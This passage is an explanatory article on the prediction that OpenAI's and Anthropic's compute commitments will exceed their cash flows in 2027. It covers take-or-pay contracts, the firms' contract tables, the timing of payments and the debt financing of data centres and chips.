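# Van Nieuwerburgh's prediction that OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments will exceed their cash flows in 2027

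## Compute commitments, cash flow and the prediction in brief

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build and sell frontier AI models, have signed multi-year contracts to buy computing capacity, known as compute commitments. The sellers have yet to deliver most of that capacity, and the two firms have yet to pay for it. Commentators credit Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) with the prediction that the two firms' commitments will exceed their cash flows in 2027. The economist presented the paper at a Brookings Institution conference on September 24–25, 2026. In October, the Indian business newspaper Mint linked the prediction to Wall Street expectations that AI spending will slow.

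Van Nieuwerburgh is a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School in New York. The conference belongs to the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity (BPEA), a journal that Brookings, a research organization in Washington, publishes twice a year. Authors present a draft at the conference, other economists discuss it in public, and the journal later publishes a revised version. Brookings labels the September text a "conference draft" on the paper's web page, *Financing the AI buildout*. The draft includes a notice that the views in each Brookings publication are solely those of its authors, and Van Nieuwerburgh is this paper's only author. Van Nieuwerburgh had an earlier version ready by March 20 and also issued the paper on October 5 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economists' work before journal publication.

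The paper's abstract and introduction focus on the cost of building data centers in the United States, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, and on who lends the money, rather than on the prediction. Brookings' podcast page, *The $10 trillion question*, leads with the same figure. So does Peck's (2026) Axios article, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, which doesn't mention a shortfall in 2027.

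The introduction contains a claim that readers could easily mistake for the prediction. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined investment of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The prediction is about 2027 and concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing capacity from hyperscalers.

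### Why frontier AI firms rent

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus, and the building and its power supply make up the rest. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to the Reuters report that Peck cites, so one such campus would have cost it about nine years of revenue at that level.

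A company can borrow for a building it cannot pay for outright, but lenders want to know who will be paying the rent in fifteen years. In a talk that markusacademy summarized in *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh compared data center leases to corporate bonds, because the landlord is in effect lending to the tenant and so wants one with strong credit. Hyperscalers have strong credit. AI model firms are startups, and Princeton's notes on the talk give this as the reason they rent the hyperscalers' capacity instead. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that a young firm may be growing very fast, but lenders have little evidence of how it would come through a change in technology, competition or regulation, so they charge it more.

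So the machines belong to other companies, including hyperscalers and neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Often the legal owner is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to hold the asset and borrow against it. If the compute buyer's credit is too weak to support the borrowing, a stronger company may add a guarantee, promising to cover some or all of the losses if the buyer stops paying. Broadcom and Google have done this for Anthropic, as Epoch AI describes.

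Renting also means that someone else owns the chips, which lose their value after around five years, according to an estimate by two Stanford economists whom Peck quotes. How much of the risk of that loss the tenant avoids depends on the contract.

### What a take-or-pay contract requires

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for delivered capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean (2026), in *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*, distinguishes this from a purchase commitment, which is a company's promise to pay its own suppliers later and often does not yet appear on its balance sheet. Both can appear in similar footnotes, but a cloud company may be owed money by its customer under a take-or-pay contract while owing money to a chipmaker under a purchase commitment.

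Delivery times matter for the prediction's 2027 date. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* notes that payments generally start when the capacity goes live, and that a gigawatt-scale data center can take 24 to 36 months to build. A firm that signed in 2025 was therefore committed immediately but would start paying in 2027 or 2028. Until then, the seller can report the whole contract as backlog while the buyer's costs barely rise.

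Once the bills start, they stay fixed whether sales rise or fall. This has lately helped Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, used the prospectus for the firm's share sale to show that compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55 percent of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had already reserved. If sales fell, these costs would take up a larger share of revenue. Anthropic's customers have made few matching commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80 percent of the firm's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that it must grow rapidly to "generate the cash flows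 necessary to satisfy these commitments".

Some compute commitments are take-or-pay for only part of their term. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the revised prospectus, puts the earliest date for giving notice in January 2027. From then on, Anthropic is locked into only about three months of fees, or less than $4 billion.

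### Measures that are easy to mix up

News reports compare many different figures for what AI firms owe and earn. Anthropic's published accounts show how far apart these figures can be for a single company.

The largest measure of Anthropic's commitments is the total value of its contracts. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at roughly $800 billion. The payments due in a single year, which are the relevant figure for a prediction about 2027, are far smaller. A payment table that Cape Fear Advisors took from the revised prospectus shows $29.2 billion in 2027. Adding leases that have not started and contracts signed later brings the expected payments to about $45.8 billion for the year ending in September 2027, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of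 the total. Some of the money may never fall due, because $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated.

Revenue is what a firm has earned from customers over a given period. Anthropic's was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. An annualized run rate scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. Peck reported that Anthropic's topped $65 billion in the second quarter. The two numbers can both be right because a fast-growing firm sells much more in June than in January, but Anthropic had not earned $65 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and that some companies calculate it from recent bookings instead of revenue.

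Profit and loss can differ greatly from cash flow. Anthropic's accounts show a loss of about $80 billion that, as Mowshowitz explains, came from revaluing notes the firm had issued to investors. The notes were convertible into shares, so they rose in value when the shares did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost. No money left the company, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. The 2025 loss, by contrast, was an operating loss of nearly twice that year's revenue, which means that the ordinary costs of the business far exceeded its sales.

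Operating cash flow is the cash a firm receives from customers minus the cash it spends on running the business. Free cash flow is what remains after also subtracting capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. A hyperscaler pays for the data centers it builds through capex, so it can have strong operating cash flow and negative free cash flow in the same year. This pressure on free cash flow is behind the shift from cash to debt described in *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. A frontier AI firm that rents its capacity mostly pays for it as a running cost, which directly reduces operating cash flow, though some leases of specific chips follow other accounting rules. The term "cash shortfall" applies however the spending is classified. It means the part of a year's bills that a firm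 must pay from savings or new funding because its own receipts do not cover it.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm signs a five-year, $10 billion take-or-pay contract in 2025. The supplier needs until the start of 2027 to build the capacity. The firm owes nothing before then, and $2 billion a year from 2027 through 2031.

Suppose also that the firm starts 2026 with $0.1 billion in cash. Customers pay it $2 billion that year, and their payments grow by 50% each year after that. Its other running costs, including staff and the computing it already rents, start at $1.5 billion and rise by $0.5 billion a year.

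| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Other running costs | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Bill under the new contract | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Operating cash flow | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Savings at start of year | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| New money needed | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

At the end of 2026 the company looks healthy. It takes in more than it spends, its savings have grown sixfold, and it reports the $10 billion in a note about future commitments, not as debt on its balance sheet. If customers paid it $0.2 billion in December, it can advertise an annual run rate of $2.4 billion, which is more than the contract's cost of $2 billion a year. But this comparison leaves out the company's other running costs, which are another $2 billion in 2027.

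In 2027 the firm has a cash shortfall of $1 billion. Its savings cover $0.6 billion, and it must find the other $0.4 billion elsewhere. Customer payments grew by 50% from 2026, but they would have had to double for the firm to break even. Gradient Flow makes the same point about the real contracts, which can cause trouble if demand simply grows more slowly than the buyer assumed at signing. If payments in the example had grown by 25%, to $2.5 billion, with the same costs, the shortfall would have been $1.5 billion, because the take-or-pay bill does not shrink with sales.

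The contract's total value makes the firm's position look worse than it is. In 2026 the firm has committed to pay five times its annual receipts, but in 2028 it can cover that year's payment with money from customers.

### A shortfall is not insolvency

A firm is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. The invented firm is short of cash in 2027, but it can still pay everyone if it raises $0.4 billion. It could sell new shares, which would leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. It could also borrow, but that would be difficult because its operating cash flow in 2028 is zero, which leaves nothing for interest. A lender would have to believe that the growth in 2029 will happen.

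The firm could also renegotiate with its supplier. If the supplier agrees to take $1.6 billion in 2027 and the other $0.4 billion in 2029, the firm needs no new money. But the supplier may have borrowed against the $2 billion it expected every year, in which case it now has a shortfall of its own. Gradient Flow, which also lists subleasing unneeded capacity as an option, expects financial stress to lead to measures like these and thinks a sudden default is unlikely. It suggests watching for changed terms under bland names such as "capacity rephasing", because after one large amendment investors can no longer count on every dollar of a seller's backlog.

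Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, nearly three times the higher of the two yearly bills above. It could use these savings to cover a shortfall, so Van Nieuwerburgh's prediction could come true for Anthropic in 2027 without the firm missing a payment.

The prediction is sometimes called the "cash-flow wall", but that phrase does not appear in the abstract or introduction of Van Nieuwerburgh's draft, which is dated September 4. On August 20 the newsletter Groundbreaker (2026), in *The Teaser Period*, had already warned of a "reset wall" of compute bills in 2027 and 2028, a term it took from American mortgages. In the mid-2000s millions of borrowers had loans with a low fixed rate for two years, after which the payment jumped by 30 to 50 percent. Roughly $1 trillion of these loans were due to reset across 2007 and 2008, on dates that anyone could read in the contracts.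 Compute commitments are similar in that respect, but the comparison is weaker on income, because a higher mortgage payment bought the household nothing new, whereas a frontier AI firm's bill comes with computing capacity that it can use to serve more customers.

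## 2025 to August 2026: the contracts and when their bills fall due

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the AI computing under contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so outsiders rely on suppliers' filings, company announcements and press reports for details of its contracts. The largest is with Oracle, which said in a June 2025 filing that a cloud deal could bring it more than $30 billion a year starting in 2027, as DIGITIMES noted. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). In October,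 OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud as part of its restructuring. Its commitment to Amazon is $138 billion over eight years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that fbroker.kz's *Расходы OpenAI на облачные услуги могут достичь к 2030 году $750 млрд* (2026) relayed in July 2026.

In its early announcements, Anthropic gave more detail about gigawatts than about dollars. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) called an agreement with Google and Broadcom "our most significant compute commitment to date" but gave no price. The agreement covers tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs and Anthropic gets through Broadcom. Anthropic's share prospectus gave firmer dollar amounts that autumn. The minimum payments shown here are from the prospectus, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

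| Buyer and supplier | Amount | Length | Expected start of delivery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | $300 billion | About 5 years | 2027 | Signed contract, cancellation terms unpublished |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | 5 to 8 years | – | Signed contract, cancellation terms unpublished |
| OpenAI, Amazon | $138 billion | 8 years | – | Signed contract, cancellation terms unpublished |
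| OpenAI, CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | – | – | Signed contract with a ceiling, partly cancelable |
| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 2026 | Binding minimum |
| Anthropic, Google (additional TPUs) | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | 2028 | Estimate, outside the prospectus's table of obligations |
| Anthropic, Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts, no price announced | – | 2027 | Signed agreement, conditional on Anthropic's commercial performance |
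| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 2026 | Binding minimum |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | 2026 | Binding minimum, except for undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | 2026 | Signed contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice |

The Anthropic rows cannot be reliably totaled, because the capacity that comes through Broadcom runs on Google's chips and may also be counted in the Google rows.

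### Which of these amounts are binding

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the firmest figures in the table. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

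No public document shows whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which come to $688 billion, or 94 percent of OpenAI's total on the AIStockWire ledger. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, treats the $22.4 billion figure for OpenAI's CoreWeave contracts as a cap rather than guaranteed revenue for CoreWeave, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

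The SpaceX contract has a three-year schedule and a 90-day exit. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called it short-term and cancelable, while SpaceX's filing described payments through May 2029. Both descriptions can be correct, although AI Productivity's *Musk Says Anthropic's SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term. The S-1 Disagrees* concluded that they could not both be.

Press estimates tend to mix binding and non-binding amounts. The Information reported that Anthropic had committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips. The prospectus lists a binding minimum of $121.3 billion, and the additional TPUs would bring the total to between $246 billion and $271 billion. Contracts also grow after they are announced. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion in November 2025, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and is now at least $44.9 billion.

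A binding minimum can also be much less than the buyer will end up paying. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, according to a funding announcement on the website of Singapore's investment fund GIC. The $110 billion minimum works out at $11 billion a year, or $2.2 billion per gigawatt if Amazon delivers all five, which is very cheap. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that buyers on several five-year contracts pay $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is within that range, at $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. Amazon's own chips may rent for less than the ones in those contracts, but probably not for a fifth as much. If Anthropic takes anything like five gigawatts, it will presumably pay Amazon several times the minimum.

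"The 2027 bill" could mean either the minimum a firm must pay or the amount it will pay if it uses the capacity it has reserved. For Anthropic, the two could differ by tens of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's target fell, then rose

In the autumn of 2025, the usual figure for OpenAI's commitments was $1.4 trillion. In an interview covered by SiliconANGLE (2025), the investor Brad Gerstner cited that figure and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with $13 billion in revenue could promise so much. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than that and suggested it would reach $100 billion by 2027, earlier than most outside estimates.

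On February 20, 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI was now aiming for roughly $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, with projected revenue of $280 billion in that final year (*OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030*, 2026). The new figure looked like a cut of more than half, but it did not last long.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
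| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments, as Gerstner described them to Altman |
| End of 2025 | $665 billion | OpenAI's estimate, for its shareholders, of its cloud purchase commitments through 2030 |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for compute spending through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Projected compute spending through 2030, from a press source |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030, in a company presentation |
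| November 2026 | $614 billion | Bernstein's estimate from disclosed contracts, through 2030 |

*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) takes the $665 billion figure from OpenAI's disclosures to shareholders. The figure suggests that the February cut was not a retreat from signed contracts, because OpenAI had already promised its cloud suppliers more than $600 billion before it adopted the $600 billion target. The cut more likely came from the part of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had announced without a firm obligation to buy.

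The lower number also leaves out later costs because the target stops at 2030. Several of the contracts run beyond that year, and Bernstein expects the yearly cost to peak in 2031, at $184 billion.

By July the projection was back up to $750 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). The increase came from new agreements with cloud companies, and the spending had caused tension between Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced by OODAloop (2026). In September the Financial Times found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautioned that the $600 billion given in February was for compute and the $856 billion was for "computing power and infrastructure", so the two figures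 may not cover the same things.

The presentation also showed that OpenAI expected negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May. The expected shortfall fell even though planned compute spending rose. Stan attributes this to partners, who finance much of the construction and so carry costs that don't appear in OpenAI's free cash flow.

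### Why the bills arrive in 2027

According to Groundbreaker, a gigawatt-scale data center takes 24 to 36 months to build, including the time to find a site, get power to it and install the machines. Payments start once the buyer has accepted the capacity, and they usually rise in steps as more of the site opens.

OpenAI confirmed its contract with Oracle in September 2025. Twenty-four months later is September 2027, and 36 months later is September 2028. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $300B to Oracle in Risky Cloud Pact* reports that the contract starts in 2027 and that its revenue increases as more facilities come online.

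Some capacity arrives sooner than this because construction can begin before the widely reported contract is signed. Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 and expects the first chips in 2027, nine to 20 months later. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a filing in which Broadcom also gives 2027 as the starting year for its 3.5 gigawatts. That capacity is in addition to one gigawatt coming online in 2026 under an earlier Google agreement, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic can use the 3.5 gigawatts only if its business continues to do well. This condition could reduce Anthropic's bill when the company would struggle to pay it.

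OpenAI's largest contract starts in 2027. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments with Google, Amazon and Microsoft all started during 2026, so 2027 will be the first full calendar year in which it pays all three. The Broadcom capacity also begins to arrive that year.

Contract signing has run well ahead of construction. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had signed contracts for ten gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a goal it had originally set for 2029 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*, 2026). When a company signs several years' worth of contracts in about 15 months, their start dates also fall close together, unless construction is delayed.

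Data center projects do fall behind schedule. The developer Crusoe is building a campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle to lease to OpenAI. Work began in 2024, but *Concentration Risk* cites people who told the technology critic Zitron that at most four of the eight buildings were working in the second half of 2026.

Zitron writes that buyers tend to pay a small fee at signing and a larger sum when the capacity is ready or nearly ready. A buyer could therefore have to pay some money in 2027 for a site due to open in January 2028.

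While the buyer waits, the supplier spends heavily on the campus and receives almost no payment, although the whole contract is already in its backlog. Groundbreaker puts the backlog of the four largest American cloud providers at more than $2.3 trillion. Backlog also includes the remaining years of contracts for data centers that are already running, whose customers pay every month, so Groundbreaker goes too far in describing all of it as "not yet billing". The total shows how much the suppliers expect to collect, but not how much of it they will start billing in 2027.

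### One payment schedule, published twice

Groundbreaker's August article took the compute commitments that frontier AI firms and their suppliers had announced or disclosed, matched them to delivery schedules, and estimated the total bills that would start in each year. Gradient Flow then summarized the results and set out what they would mean for OpenAI. Because it relied on the same analysis, its agreement with Groundbreaker is not independent support.

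The most important number is OpenAI's compute bill, which JRT Studio's *Thoughts On The AI Reset Wall* reads from the chart as rising from $37 billion in 2026 to $132 billion in 2027. In the calculation, which uses OpenAI's own revenue plan, committed compute alone will exceed 200 percent of revenue in 2027. The ratio peaks that year, but the bill can keep growing afterward as long as revenue grows faster.

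If $132 billion is more than twice planned revenue, the plan assumed revenue below $66 billion in 2027. OpenAI expected about $36 billion in 2026, according to the July presentation, so the plan assumed growth of less than about 83 percent. That is rapid by most standards, but even $66 billion is far short of the $100 billion Altman had talked about. At $100 billion, the same bill would be 132 percent of revenue.

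Gradient Flow adds that revenue would have to grow about 217 percent a year from 2025 for compute to fall to 100 percent of revenue. Growth of 217 percent means that revenue becomes 3.17 times as large each year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, according to Reuters, which gives:

- 2026: $13 billion × 3.17 = $41.2 billion
- 2027: $41.2 billion × 3.17 = $130.6 billion

The result is within about 1 percent of the $132 billion bill, so the arithmetic is right. Starting from $13.1 billion instead of $13 billion would account for nearly all of the difference. A reader could easily misread the calculation and multiply by 2.17 instead of 3.17, which would give only $61 billion, less than half of the bill.

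The first of the two years is nearly over, and OpenAI is behind the path. With revenue of $36 billion in 2026 instead of $41.2 billion, OpenAI would have to increase revenue by 267 percent in 2027 to reach $132 billion. Even that would cover only its payments to compute suppliers, leaving nothing for staff, marketing or other expenses.

JRT Studio instead describes a gap of about $90 billion between the 2027 bill and OpenAI's annualized revenue of $40 billion in the summer of 2026. Comparing 2027 costs with 2026 revenue in effect assumes that the company stops growing. Under the revenue plan, the gap for compute is at least $66 billion.

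The analysis finds about $375 billion of compute costs from 2026 through 2030 that revenue will not cover. Once the other costs of the business are included, OpenAI would need $400 billion to $500 billion of outside money. OpenAI's own forecast for the same five years is a good deal lower, at $278 billion of negative free cash flow. Some of that difference must come from revenue assumptions and from the partner financing that Stan describes, but nobody can tell how much each contributes without the underlying contract list.

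Zitron complains about this, calling the Groundbreaker article "full of incorrect numbers" and noting that it cites no sources, though he agrees with its central argument about 2027. He doesn't specify which numbers are wrong, but the chart's figure for 2026 may be one of them. AI Usage Global's *OpenAI Projects $50 Billion Compute Spend for 2026* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a court the company would spend $50 billion on computing power that year. That is $13 billion more than the chart shows. If a count of disclosed contracts misses that much in 2026, it may be too low for 2027 as well. JRT Studio also thinks that $132 billion is probably a minimum, since it can include only the deals that outsiders know about.

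Zitron estimates the 2027 total differently, from forecasts of cloud companies' revenue. UBS expects the two frontier AI firms to provide 48 percent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2027, a share Zitron puts at $84 billion to $100 billion. Barclays expects them to spend about $40 billion with Amazon, and Zitron adds at least $50 billion for Microsoft. The essay rounds this up to more than $200 billion, but the listed amounts add up to $174 billion to $190 billion. They exclude Oracle, and adding even the $30 billion a year in Oracle's June 2025 filing would push the total past $200 billion. These are sales forecasts, so they include spending above the contractual minimums.

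No one has published an equivalent ratio for Anthropic that uses its revenue plan, but it would be much lower than OpenAI's. Sean calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is about 1.03 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so even if revenue stopped growing, the commitments would roughly equal revenue.

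### How far the result depends on delivery dates

A yearly bill depends heavily on the month in which each site opens, even when the contract's total value is fixed. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year over five years. If Oracle delivered all the capacity on January 1, 2027, OpenAI would owe $60 billion that year. If the capacity arrived evenly through the year, half of it would be in use on average, and the bill would be $30 billion. If it arrived evenly over the 12 months starting July 1, OpenAI would owe only $7.5 billion in 2027.

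The same reasoning applies to the whole schedule. Suppose $37 billion of the $132 billion is for capacity already running in 2026 and the other $95 billion is for new capacity, with equal bills each month. A six-month delay would remove half of the new bills and reduce the total to $84.5 billion.

| OpenAI's 2027 compute bill | As a share of $66 billion in revenue | As a share of $100 billion in revenue |
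|---|---|---|
| $132 billion (sites open on schedule) | 200% | 132% |
| $84.5 billion (new sites open six months late) | 128% | 85% |

With the delay, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 155 percent a year from 2025, instead of 217 percent, to match the bill. If the new sites open gradually, as the Oracle contract provides, the delay would reduce the 2027 bill even more. JRT Studio similarly guesses that late construction could shrink the gap it estimates from $90 billion to $50 billion. The bills would move into 2028, when OpenAI might have more revenue to pay them. But getting chips late would also leave OpenAI with less capacity to sell, which could lower its 2027 revenue. The table holds revenue fixed, so it somewhat overstates how much delay would help.

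Bernstein's estimate of $614 billion in cumulative costs through 2030 provides a check on the timing. It assumes that every identified contract runs to schedule, but 杨 reports that construction delays, cancellations and changes in hardware purchasing could reduce or postpone the spending. Groundbreaker's figures for 2026 and 2027 account for $169 billion of the total, leaving $445 billion for the next three years, or about $148 billion a year. For both sources to be right, OpenAI's bill would have to more than triple in 2027 and then grow slowly until 2031. This is possible if most of the sites open around the same time. A steadier climb toward Bernstein's peak of $184 billion would put less of the spending in 2027 and more in 2029 and 2030.

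OpenAI's own forecasts also imply a smaller cash shortfall in 2027 than the schedule does. In June it expected to burn $57 billion that year, and by December the forecast was $40 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If OpenAI paid $132 billion for compute and took in $66 billion, it would burn $66 billion before salaries and other costs. It must therefore be expecting a smaller compute bill in 2027, higher revenue, or more help from partners than the schedule allows for.

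The August schedule's most specific claim is that OpenAI's cash would turn negative in the first quarter of 2027 if it raised no new capital. OpenAI reportedly had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, after burning $3.7 billion in the first quarter. It then forecast burning $25 billion in all of 2026, which would leave about $52 billion at the end of the year. If it burned $57 billion a year after that, it would run out in late November 2027. The December forecasts have OpenAI burning more in 2026, $45 billion, and less in 2027. It would then start 2027 with about $32 billion and run out in mid-October. On either forecast, OpenAI would need new money before the end of 2027, but more than six months later than the August schedule suggested.

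## March to September 2026: how lenders came to depend on the two firms

OpenAI or Anthropic could cover a cash shortfall from savings or new funding, so a shortfall alone would not cost anyone else money. Other companies would start to lose money if either firm stopped paying for its computing. By the summer of 2026, many of them had borrowed or lent on the expectation that those payments would continue.

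In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh attributed this dependence to the hyperscalers' credit. All five have investment-grade ratings, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating, and he judged that such firms could not support large-scale infrastructure financing on their own. He wrote that by buying capacity from hyperscalers, the two firms were "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness".

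This puts the hyperscaler between the frontier AI firm and the lender. If Anthropic stopped paying Amazon, Amazon would still owe rent to its landlords, and the landlords could still repay their banks. That protection depends on the hyperscaler's own finances, and Van Nieuwerburgh warned that hyperscalers rely on a fairly small number of AI developers and business clients. Hyperscalers also own some of their data centers and lease others. If demand fell, a hyperscaler could move work into the buildings it owns and give up leased ones where its leases allow, which would pass the loss to landlords.

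### Hyperscalers outgrow their own cash

The five hyperscalers' combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The September draft's figures for that year are $800.5 billion of capex and $707.1 billion of operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The capex figure includes projects unrelated to AI but excludes data centers that the companies lease.

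Other measures give different dates for the crossing point. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, dates it to the third quarter of 2025, but for a single quarter and for "America's largest tech firms". A St. Louis Fed paper that followed ten technology companies into early 2026 found that data center builders' AI investment nearly matched their operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). The companies are also borrowing much more. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first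 half of 2026.

Unlike bonds, many lease obligations do not appear on a company's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets. Hepp cites a similar figure from another agency, S&P, which found that hyperscalers had signed about $675 billion of leases that had not yet started.

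When a hyperscaler leases a data center, the landlord must finance construction and usually borrows most of the money, often through an SPV. The March draft includes a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' new computing will require $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors supplying more than half. About $1.15 trillion of the total would be debt, including $800 billion of private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market.

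On those figures, debt pays for 40 percent of the investment. But Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers spend much of their own money on chips, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply. Debt on the buildings is therefore around 70 to 80 percent of their value.

Leverage can be higher still, as in the paper's main example, Meta's Hyperion data center, which is unrelated to OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against about $30 billion of assets. The owners' equity is the remaining $3 billion, so a 10 percent fall in the value of the assets would wipe it out, and a 20 percent fall would leave the assets worth $3 billion less than the debt.

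The lenders have some protection against this. Meta will rent Hyperion under four-year leases starting in 2029, and if it leaves early and Hyperion sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. The project's income also exceeds its debt payments. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, 许's Chinese summary of the Brookings podcast, gives a coverage ratio of about 1.15, so income could fall by 13 percent before the project missed a payment. The owners' stake could therefore be worthless on paper while the lenders were still being paid in full.

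Meta pays extra to keep the debt off its balance sheet. The joint venture borrowed at 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds, and the difference adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

### A chip financing that rests on Anthropic's payments

Three months after the March draft, Anthropic obtained chips by a different route, in which suppliers guaranteed debt without buying the equipment themselves. On June 9, Broadcom (2026) announced a $35 billion financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. It pays for more than one gigawatt of computing for Anthropic, in data centers run by a company called Fluidstack. According to Epoch AI, which puts the debt at $34.5 billion, it works as follows:

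1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. An SPV borrows from investors, with the future lease payments as its source of income.
3. The SPV draws the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year and buys the chips as they arrive. It should have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the chips. If a sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom pays what the senior lenders are still owed.

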